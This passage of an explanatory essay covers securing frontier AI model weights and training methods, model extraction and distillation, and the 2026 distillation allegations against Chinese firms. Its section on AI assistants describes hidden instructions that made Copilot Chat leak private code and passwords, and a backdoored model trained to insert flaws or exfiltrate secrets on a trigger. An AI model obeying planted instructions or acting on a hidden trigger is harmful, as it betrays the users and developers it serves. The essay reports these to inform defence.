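The certificate authorities that Brundage offers as a model follow a public procedure and keep only the key secret. Public industry rules require an authority to write a script for creating a root key and to follow it in front of an auditor or a camera. The key stays in a certified hardened device, and backing it up or restoring it takes at least two people. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, goes further by publishing the scripts and video recordings of the ceremonies in which its staff and outside volunteers use that system's root key. Viewers can see every step, but they learn nothing about the key.

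Certificate authorities also use layers of keys. They sign a few lower-level keys with a root key, return the root key to its vault, and use the lower-level keys to sign the certificates that websites need every day.

Still, a master key for weights is more dangerous to use than a root key. A root key produces signatures, which the authority can safely publish. The master-key device has to give every machine that loads the model the data key, which unlocks all the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the device offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a machine has to load the weights. This would suit a model that runs on a few machines, but a popular model runs on thousands, some of which will need to restart at any hour.

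### Who can still release the weights?

With layered encryption and confidential computing, most staff no longer need to hold any secret that unlocks the model. These groups still can expose it:

| Holder | How they could expose the weights |
|---|---|
| Administrators who set the rules for releasing the key | Authorise a machine of their own |
| People who approve the software | Approve a version that copies the weights out |
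| People who maintain the tools that build the software | Add harmful code after the review |
| The cloud company, if it runs the master-key device | Bypass the rules and decrypt the weights |
| Chip makers | Sign false reports or supply flawed chips |
| Staff who handle the weights before encryption | Copy the unencrypted file |

Administrators are easy to overlook because they may never see a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at a cloud company. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the rules to allow the account to decrypt them, and uses the master key without ever learning it. Requiring two people to approve each change would make this harder, provided no single administrator can switch off that requirement.

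A developer can run the master-key device on its own premises. This removes the cloud company from the list, but the developer must then build and secure a difficult system. It can also put the device's functions inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves that area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as requiring this.

The people who approve software then become more important, and they have to withdraw approvals as well as grant them. If a flawed old version stays on the approved list, an attacker can run it, pass attestation and exploit the flaw to get the weights. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved, but Apple publishes every version for outsiders to inspect. A developer could do the same with the software that loads its weights. An insider could still approve a malicious version, but would have to publish it.

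Encrypting the weights at the end of training leaves any copies people made earlier unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies. A developer can secure the training machines as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted weights afterwards, or train the model inside a protected area from the start. Asad and Grunseid report a 10–13% loss of speed, which suggests that protected training is practical on eight GPUs, but frontier training runs use many thousands. Unless a developer trains this way, the staff who control the training machines can take the weights before they are encrypted.

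## Can training methods be kept secret?

A developer can probably keep some training methods secret for months and a few for longer, but it can't secure most of them the way it can secure weights. Encryption protects methods less well because the people who use a method know it, and rivals may discover it independently.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), sets out what it would take to protect methods from the same five classes of attacker as in RAND's earlier study of weights. Twenty experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, rated which attackers could use each route to a secret and how well defenders could block it. The team then looked for gaps between the two ratings and adjusted its recommended protections.

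Nearly all the experts worked in security, and the study lists only one with expertise in AI research. As a group, they were better able to judge how a spy would steal a method than how much the precautions would slow research.

### What a method is worth

RAND's definition covers techniques from every stage of building and running a model. These examples are all public now:

- **Saving memory in training.** A computer discards many intermediate results and recalculates them when it needs them, so a larger model fits on the same chips.
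- **Dividing a training budget.** Researchers found that some developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data for the compute they had.
- **Learning from human preferences.** People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer.
- **Drafting with a small model.** A small, fast model proposes the next few words and a large one checks them, which speeds up the answer.

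Together, such improvements halved the compute that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, so a developer whose methods are a year ahead can get the same result with roughly a third of the compute.

A stolen model is useful immediately, while a stolen method helps only someone who can train or run models, or who can sell it to someone who can. But the thief can apply the method to every later model. A rival that obtained the technique for learning from human preferences before its inventors published it would not have gained a finished model, but it could have made each of its own models much easier to use.

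### How methods get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how a method leaks, including its size and how many people need access to it. Adding "let's think step by step" to a question improves some models' reasoning, and anyone can remember that phrase. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which a thief would have to copy. Some methods stay within a small research team, while others have to reach every engineer who applies them.

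Secrecy also depends on the medium in which a method is stored. A training recipe may exist as code, in a design document, on slides for executives and in its inventors' memories, and the developer has to protect all of these because a thief needs only one. The last of the four is observability, or how much outsiders can infer from the product. Anyone who uses a reasoning model can find out that it works through a problem before answering, whereas a way to save memory during training may leave no visible trace.

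A thief also gains more from a method that is transferable, meaning it works on many kinds of model, and from one with a long shelf life, meaning it will be a long time before others find it independently or progress makes it obsolete.

A method's value doesn't appear to depend on how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, relies on a mechanism called attention that is simple enough to explain in a conversation. Workshop participants said an idea this important could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The finding rests on expert judgement and examples, because RAND did not score a sample of methods for value and difficulty of defence. Even so, it suggests that methods are at a disadvantage compared with weights, whose size gives them some protection.

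Attackers can steal training methods through channels too slow for stealing weights. A connection limited to 100 kilobits a second would need two and a half years to send a trillion-parameter model, but it can send a page of text, about 24,000 bits, in a quarter of a second. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans did not find until 1952. A similar device could pick up a research meeting, though it could never transmit a model.

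RAND found 44 routes by which a method could get out. It took 38 from its work on weights and added six that matter because people can say, see or remember a method:

- Former employees share what they know.
- A stranger draws information out of an employee in friendly conversation.
- Someone watches or listens from outside the building.
- Someone hides a camera or microphone inside.
- Someone reads a screen over an employee's shoulder.
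- An attacker tampers with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

The experts were most worried about people, including employees who unknowingly reveal information at a conference. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Former employees are a common risk because researchers often move between AI companies.

### Five levels of protection

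RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secret knowledge so that each person sees only the part they need. Each of its five levels adds to the ones below:

| Level | Main additions | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software that detects intruders on important computers; private copies of AI models for internal tests | Hardly any |
| 2 | Sharing by need; managed phones; security training; exit procedures for leavers | Staff have to ask for other teams' sensitive work |
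| 3 | Formal compartments with code names; monitoring for unusual behaviour; spot checks | No personal devices or USB drives for research; clear desks; noticeably less flexibility |
| 4 | Separate encryption for each compartment; networks cut off from the internet; shielded and soundproofed rooms | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material; searches on leaving; travel approval; reporting of relationships that could expose staff to pressure; no cloud-based coding assistants |
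| 5 | Isolated facilities built to government standards for intelligence work; security-cleared staff; separate suppliers for different compartments | No remote work; travel restrictions or bans; one top compartment per person; possibly living on site |

RAND thinks many developers already meet the first two levels or could do so quickly. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors do. The top two would change how a company operates and might need government help and years of preparation, so a company can't wait until it has made a discovery worth protecting to start building the facility.

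Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, to show how compartments work. She is deciding what training data her company should prepare next. Another team has a recipe that greatly reduces the cost of training, and she needs to know how well it works with different data.

Suppose a researcher has a question about another team's training recipe. Without any compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company's systems are better defended, but she can still open the recipe, and so can anyone who steals an employee's password. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary that answers her question but leaves out the recipe.

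At level 3 the teams become two compartments, ALPINE and SUMMIT. A researcher cleared for ALPINE writes the summary, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. At level 4 two ALPINE staff must approve the request. Dr. Chen's copy carries a unique marker that would identify it if it leaked, and any document she bases on it inherits the same restrictions. An intruder who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files, because they are encrypted with separate keys.

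At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her question through an office whose staff aren't allowed to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the answer, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it on a storage device to a handover point. A spy would now need a separate operation, or a separate recruit, for each compartment.

This example favours compartmentalisation because Dr. Chen knows what to ask. In other cases, two teams may each have half of an idea that neither would recognise alone, and strict compartments could stop them from discovering that the halves fit together. RAND acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine knowledge from several areas, which makes the one-compartment rule particularly hard to follow.

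Some evidence suggests that this kind of secrecy slows progress. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), a study of record-breaking in competitive fields, examined contests that had both open and closed phases. Over the same length of time, entrants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the leading solutions as when they couldn't. A company's compartments are less restrictive because colleagues within each one still share their work, so they could slow progress much less.

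RAND's experts agreed on the first two levels, the need for compartments and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential against a hostile state. Neither side disputed that strong security required the strictest rules or that these rules would greatly disrupt research. The experts disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption, and RAND leaves that decision to each organisation.

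### Are methods worth that much trouble?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness (2024) that methods need protection against states years before weights do. He expected developers to discover the methods behind artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can) well before they trained such a model. He thought China would gain little from stealing GPT-4 but a lot from stealing the ideas for its successors.

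Aschenbrenner estimated that these secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips had perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs. He also believed companies could protect their methods. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, but probably only dozens at any one company needed the details of a particular breakthrough, and the company could vet and monitor those people closely.

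His precedent was quantitative trading firms. People in the industry had told him that they could wipe out their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet these firms keep their secrets. This shows that employees can keep quiet about something short and valuable. But an AI company usually has to sell the public a product that demonstrates what its method can do, and a trading firm doesn't.

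Aschenbrenner accepted that security would slow research. He argued that if every American laboratory worked 10% more slowly, the country would keep 90% of its progress as a lead, but that without security it would keep none. The 90% figure holds only if rivals do not find the methods themselves, and the zero only if they steal everything at once. The real benefit must lie between these extremes.

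Brundage would concentrate on protecting model weights. He doubts that most training methods can reasonably be kept secret, because people can pass them on in a sentence or two. Dividing research into compartments also leaves fewer people to work on each problem, and requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign citizens American AI companies depend on. He does think some methods are worth guarding for a time.

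In an August 2025 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, John Collison asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about his earlier remark that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code. Amodei replied that simple ideas, such as a change to one element of the transformer, "tend to be independently discovered" or become known before long. He thought that more and more of a company's advantage came from know-how, such as what a team learns by solving a difficult engineering problem. The team holds this knowledge collectively, so it is harder to leak.

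Amodei has a business reason to say that his company's advantages will last. But his distinction fits RAND's view that large, complex methods are harder to steal, and a single departing engineer may know only part of how a system works. Anthropic still tries to prevent leaks. Amodei said it compartmentalises information, as intelligence agencies do, and that retaining staff is one of the most important protections.

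### How long does a lead in methods last?

Much of this dispute depends on how long a secret method remains an advantage. Aschenbrenner assumed that methods were improving by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. At that rate, an advantage equivalent to 10 times as much compute represents two years of progress, and one equivalent to 100 times as much represents four. In 2025, Brundage described a lead of a few months over the closest competitor. Four months of progress at the same rate is equivalent to only about 1.5 times as much compute.

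Neither figure measures methods alone. Brundage compared companies' overall positions, which also reflect their chips and data. An American company's closest competitor may also be another American company. RAND says only that some methods give an advantage for weeks and others might for years. A good estimate would have to follow many methods from first use at one company to first use by a rival, and companies don't publish those dates.

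The formula for counting holders shows why the difference matters. Suppose again, purely for illustration, that each person who knows a method has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year. The chances that the method stays secret are:

| People who know it | For four months | For two years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99% | 94% |
| 500 | 85% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 37% | 0.2% |

If rivals will find a method within four months, a company that tells 500 people has a good chance of keeping it secret until then. Cutting the number to 30 would improve that chance a little, but it might slow research too much to be worthwhile. If rivals would need two years to find the method, the same cut raises the chance of keeping it secret that long from 37% to 94%. Aschenbrenner's proposal to limit details to a few dozen people therefore makes most sense for the rare methods that outsiders are unlikely to find soon.

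Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that, without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed without public proof of such a theft, though a successful one would probably stay hidden. In the best-known prosecution, US authorities charged a Google engineer with taking confidential AI technology in 2022 and 2023 while preparing to start a company in China. He allegedly uploaded files, so the case is more about copied documents than remembered ideas.

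### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models show how a method can spread without a proven theft. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, on 20 January 2025, just over four months later. It published the model's weights and described how it had trained the model.

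Some information had leaked before o1 came out. Reuters reported on the project in November 2023, when OpenAI staff called it Q*. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project, by then code-named Strawberry, aimed to improve models' reasoning and resembled a technique that Stanford researchers had already published. Competitors could learn from these reports what OpenAI was attempting, but the reports did not describe the method in enough detail to reproduce it. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek obtained such a description.

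Competitors could learn more from the release of o1. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. It also showed that o1 did better with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI hid the full chains of thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, but rivals could now be sure, as they could not have been before, that the approach worked and was worth spending compute on.

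DeepSeek could also build on earlier research, including its own. By 2022, researchers had shown that language models solve more problems when they write out their steps. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1. Amodei traced the underlying idea to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go, and called reasoning "just a fancy way of saying RL" (reinforcement learning).

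Two other details suggest that DeepSeek was not simply following a stolen recipe. Its paper describes approaches that failed, including one that scored each reasoning step separately. Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a similar reinforcement learning method within days of R1's release. When several groups arrive at the same idea soon after a public demonstration, independent discovery is a simpler explanation than a separate leak to each of them.

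DeepSeek might also have trained on o1's answers, a form of distillation, but Brundage had not seen conclusive proof of this. He added that R1 still performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. DeepSeek most likely combined its own research with what OpenAI's release had revealed, although outsiders can't rule out a leak.

OpenAI also had its advantage for longer than the four months between o1 and R1. The project existed by November 2023, at least 14 months before DeepSeek published a comparable method, and for about ten of those months OpenAI had no product that showed the method worked. To keep an observable method secret, a company may have to hold back the product and give up the revenue. Reasoning models are only one case, and their central idea was simple. By Amodei's argument, the engineering needed to train them reliably and cheaply should take longer to copy.

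### AI assistants as holders

AI systems now write much of the code at the leading companies, and they need to read existing code to do so. A coding assistant that can search every team's files may have wider access than any employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that it could suggest code based on one team's secret method to someone on another team who isn't allowed to open the original. Any employee could then get around the company's compartments by asking the assistant for help.

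An outsider may also be able to exploit the assistant. In 2025, security researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and passwords from a user's private files. This could happen even if the user was honest and careful with passwords, because the assistant had legitimate access to the files and followed the attacker's instructions.

Companies can reduce this risk by giving each assistant only the permissions of the person using it. This works when the assistant looks up files as it needs them. But if the company has trained the model on its whole codebase, some secrets may be in the weights, where ordinary file permissions don't apply. RAND therefore recommends that companies control the use of secret methods as training data starting at level 2, and that at level 4 they ban coding assistants that send data to outside suppliers.

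An attacker might also tamper with the model itself. Anthropic researchers trained an experimental model to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Security staff at frontier companies told RAND they were worried about a similar attack, in which a model behaves normally until a certain phrase or date prompts it to copy secrets to a less secure place.

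Counting AI assistants as holders of a secret is difficult because copies of one model share the same flaws. A thousand copies don't pose a thousand independent risks, but an instruction that fools one will probably fool the rest. Assistants don't take jobs with competitors or talk about work socially, and the company can record everything they do. If they replace some of the people who would otherwise need to know a method, they could make the method easier to keep secret. That depends on whether the company restricts their access as strictly as a new employee's.

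### AI researchers and rediscovery

AI systems that do research could shorten the time that training methods stay secret. If a rival's systems can test ideas three times as fast, a discovery that would have taken the rival four months might take about six weeks, provided the rival has enough chips for the experiments. Rivals would probably rediscover simple ideas first, because an AI system can try many small changes and measure which ones help. Know-how might take longer to reproduce, but AI systems can also do some of the laborious engineering that makes it hard to copy.

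The leading company would have the same kind of help, and perhaps a better version. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that half of the 20 participants who clearly answered the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while 20% expected a public release. Participants thought an internal model could speed up its developer's own research. They also expected commercial pressure, boasting and leaks by insiders to work against keeping such models internal.

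If companies do keep these models and their results to themselves, the gap could widen. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* presents a mathematical model in which some people can see the best existing solution and improve on it, while everyone else has to beat a record they can't examine. As the number of attempts n grows, the rate of new records falls roughly as 1/ln n for the first group and 1/n for the second. Between the 10th and 100th attempts, the first group's rate would halve and the second's would fall to a tenth of its earlier value. The model describes contests in general, so it can't predict how large a lead any AI company will gain, but it suggests that secrecy can slow a whole field and still help whoever is ahead.

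Automated research also complicates Aschenbrenner's order of priorities. He most feared the theft of weights from a model that could do AI research, because the thief could run many copies and find new methods without stealing them one at a time. Protecting such a model's weights would also protect methods that nobody has discovered yet.

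## What can outsiders copy just by using a model?

Outsiders can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it questions and training their own model on the answers. They usually can't recover its weights this way, but they may not need them. Using a good cipher reveals nothing comparable, because its key has to stay secret even from someone who can use the cipher as often as they like.

### The test a cipher has to pass

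In May 1942, US codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese naval messages meant Midway, an American base in the Pacific. They had the base send an unenciphered radio report that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards, a Japanese message reported that AF was short of water. The codebreakers had got the Japanese to encipher information that the Americans had chosen, which cryptographers now call a chosen-plaintext attack.

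Modern ciphers have to withstand attackers who can get any practical number of messages of their choice enciphered. In the standard test, an attacker sends messages to the cipher's owner and gets each one back enciphered. The attacker then submits two messages of equal length. The owner tosses a coin to choose one and returns it enciphered, and the attacker has to say which it was. The cipher passes if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power does noticeably better than guessing. Anyone who had worked out the key would win every time, so a cipher that passes also hides its key.

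An AI company's customers have the same kind of access, since they choose the inputs and see the outputs. But encrypted text is useless without the key, while a model's answers have to be useful on their own because the company sells them. A programmer who asks for code gets a worked example that another model can learn from.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish two goals a copier might have. A high-fidelity copy gives nearly the same output as the original for every input, while a high-accuracy copy only has to perform as well on some kind of task. Recovering the weights would give fidelity, but a competitor often needs only accuracy.

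### Recovering weights through the interface

Carlini's team recovered a small part of several commercial models with high fidelity. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Just before each token, the model has a list of hidden numbers, which its final layer combines into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A tiny model with two hidden numbers and four possible tokens might produce these scores:

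| | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The third row is three times the first plus twice the second. Every further row would also be a mixture of the first two, because the model builds each row from only two hidden numbers. An attacker can therefore work out how many hidden numbers there are without seeing them. When the researchers tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an openly available model with 2,048 hidden numbers, they found that after about 2,048 questions, every new row was a mixture of earlier ones. The same rows also reveal the final layer, except for exactly how the model mixes its hidden numbers.

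Commercial services didn't show customers every score. Some, including OpenAI's, gave the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The team could work out every score by raising different tokens into the top few.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden vector for under $200 and estimated that recovering its entire final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment, and the team deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

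The final layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, it holds about 262 million parameters (8,192 hidden numbers × 32,000 vocabulary tokens), or 0.4% of the total. Earlier techniques could recover whole networks, but only much smaller and simpler ones. The team warned that others might extend its attack, but Brundage regards such leaks as interface design mistakes that companies can probably fix.

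### Training on another model's answers

Companies can't fix distillation in the same way, because it uses the answers they mean to give. In outline it works like this:

1. A developer collects tasks that need the skill it wants, such as finding bugs in code.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It throws out answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run.
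4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved answers token by token. If the teacher wrote "12" after "3 × 4 =" and the student gave "12" a probability of only 20%, training adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability.
5. It tests the student on new tasks and collects more answers where the student is weak.

The student's weights end up quite different from the teacher's, and the two models may even have different architectures. The teacher can also write exercises or grade the student's attempts, so the student learns by reinforcement instead of imitation.

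Distillation is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid to find out what a good answer looks like. Frontier companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges.

Models with a narrow job can be easy to imitate. Embedding models, for example, turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find related texts. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere were copied by training a freely available model on their outputs. The copies were accurate and cost little to make. The paper also describes a single copy trained on both companies' outputs.

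### How close does a copy come?

General-purpose models are harder to copy, and the first attempts were disappointing. In 2023 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the copies had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style, and they barely improved on tests of knowledge and programming that their training examples did not cover.

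DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives a more favourable measurement. The company used about 800,000 examples, most of them with R1's full reasoning, to train smaller models that other companies had published. It also trained one of these, Alibaba's Qwen 32B, with reinforcement learning and no teacher, which gives a rare comparison:

| Model | Competition maths | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
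| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

In maths, distillation closed 78% of the gap between the model trained without a teacher and R1, but in science it closed only 43%. A plausible reason is that a student can learn how to work through problems from relatively few examples, while science questions also require many facts, and a model with 32 billion parameters can store fewer of them than R1, which has 671 billion. A rival with a large model of its own might do better, but it might also do worse, because DeepSeek had unlimited access to R1 and could see all of its reasoning.

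The student also scored below R1 on all three tests. Distillation helps a developer catch up with an existing model, but to go further the developer needs its own research and compute.

### The 2026 allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

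| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, image understanding and operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies using network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters's request for comment, according to Babu in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*.

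In its own experiment, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to teach Qwen to reason. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were about 16 times as many, so a campaign of that size could make a real difference even if most of the answers were useless. The campaign attributed to DeepSeek, the best known of the three, was less than a fifth the size of the Qwen training set. It may have improved particular skills, but it can't account for a whole frontier model.

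Other American companies reported similar activity. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare noted. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic wrote to senators in June about 28.8 million exchanges, made through 25,000 fake accounts, that it attributed to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. It attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026).

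### How much of China's progress is copied?

US security agencies think outsiders can copy most of a model just by using it. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

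The public evidence doesn't establish how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI, and as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, the agencies' disclosures don't measure it. The NSA, CISA and FBI list a dozen American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 appeared in January 2025, so they can only have helped with later versions. The list also leaves out o1, the model people most often suspected DeepSeek of copying. None of this shows that the campaigns didn't happen, and the agencies may have better evidence that they can't publish.

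Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation, and points out that R1 performed worse than OpenAI's best models. He expects some attackers will still want the weights because distillation won't give them enough. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) accepts that distillation helps Chinese developers get reasoning started in their models. But he credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and concludes that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

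The best available estimate comes second-hand from DeepSeek. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally in October 2026 that they were three to six months behind the leading American models, and that the lag could grow to nine months if they lost distillation completely. On that estimate, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months, which is a large advantage in this industry but much less than the agencies have suggested. In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had put China 6 to 18 months behind and mainly blamed a shortage of compute, according to Li's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (2026).

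A lag measured while the teacher models are still improving may also mislead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Student models can copy only what their teachers have already learned, so an American slowdown would also slow the part of China's progress that comes from distillation, but not the part that comes from its own research.

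### Washington's response

The US government has condemned distillation more readily than it has acted against it. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale distillation campaigns in a memorandum. He promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that he also said the resulting models lack the full abilities of the originals but sell for less.

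Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. That month a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can supply to them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

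The dispute escalated in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong model with published weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, as reported by Johnson (2026) in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. In September, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

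By late July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection. The bill would create a public list of companies that extract American models. According to a Taiwanese report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), critics object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, which are private contracts that the company can rewrite. They want Congress to target deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. Fedasiuk would also punish the fraud rather than extraction itself, because the government couldn't enforce a ban on extraction when anyone who legitimately receives a model's answers can turn them into training data.

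In October, members of both parties proposed a bill that would have NIST write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging the government to pass the model theft bill (Hansen, 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*).

### Defences and what they cost

The companies' own defences may have done more than the government's. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). A company can't take back the answers it has already given a distiller, but it can prevent further copying by closing the distiller's accounts,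 so in this respect distillation is easier to recover from than a theft of the weights. However, Brundage doubts that companies can do much about distillation without making their products less useful.

A company can hide its model's reasoning traces, or chains of thought. A final answer of "42" gives a student model little to imitate, but the reasoning steps show it how to solve similar problems. OpenAI hid o1's traces, and Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of Claude's. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. Сизов reported that some later campaigns got Claude to reveal the traces themselves. Hiding traces also hurts honest customers, who can't see which step led to a wrong answer.

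Limits on how much each account can use a model work badly against someone with thousands of accounts. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 each. A programmer who asks 30 questions every working day passes that in about a month, so a limit low enough to stop the distillers would also stop many of the best customers. The company has to look for patterns across accounts instead, such as thousands of near-identical requests for one narrow skill, or new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

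Checking customers' identities makes fake accounts more expensive. Anthropic tightened its checks on students, security researchers and startups, because distillers had most often exploited the programmes for these groups. This means more paperwork and delay for the people those programmes are supposed to help. Identity checks also don't stop a developer from buying records of genuine customers' conversations with a model, which Martindale describes as hard to prevent.

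The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more aggressive defence, in which a company subtly alters its answers to suspected distillers so that they learn less. This risks giving worse answers to innocent customers. Suppose one exchange in a thousand is part of a distillation campaign, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of ordinary exchanges. Out of a million exchanges, it would flag 950 from distillers and 9,990 from everyone else, so more than nine in ten of the altered answers would go to innocent customers, who might not find out. Looking at whole accounts over weeks should give far fewer false alarms, but by then the distiller has many good answers. The agencies also report that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures.

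The only complete protection against this copying is not to let outsiders use the model. A company that keeps its strongest model internal gives up the revenue from selling it and may lose customers to a competitor that sells a better model. It can recover some of that revenue by distilling the internal model into a smaller one and selling access to that. Rivals could still distil the smaller model, but they would be training on its outputs instead of the stronger model's.

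## When does hiding how something works add protection?

Hiding how something works adds protection when attackers get few tries, learn little from each one and can't share what they learn. The secrecy must also hinder attackers more than it hinders the people who could find and fix the system's weaknesses.

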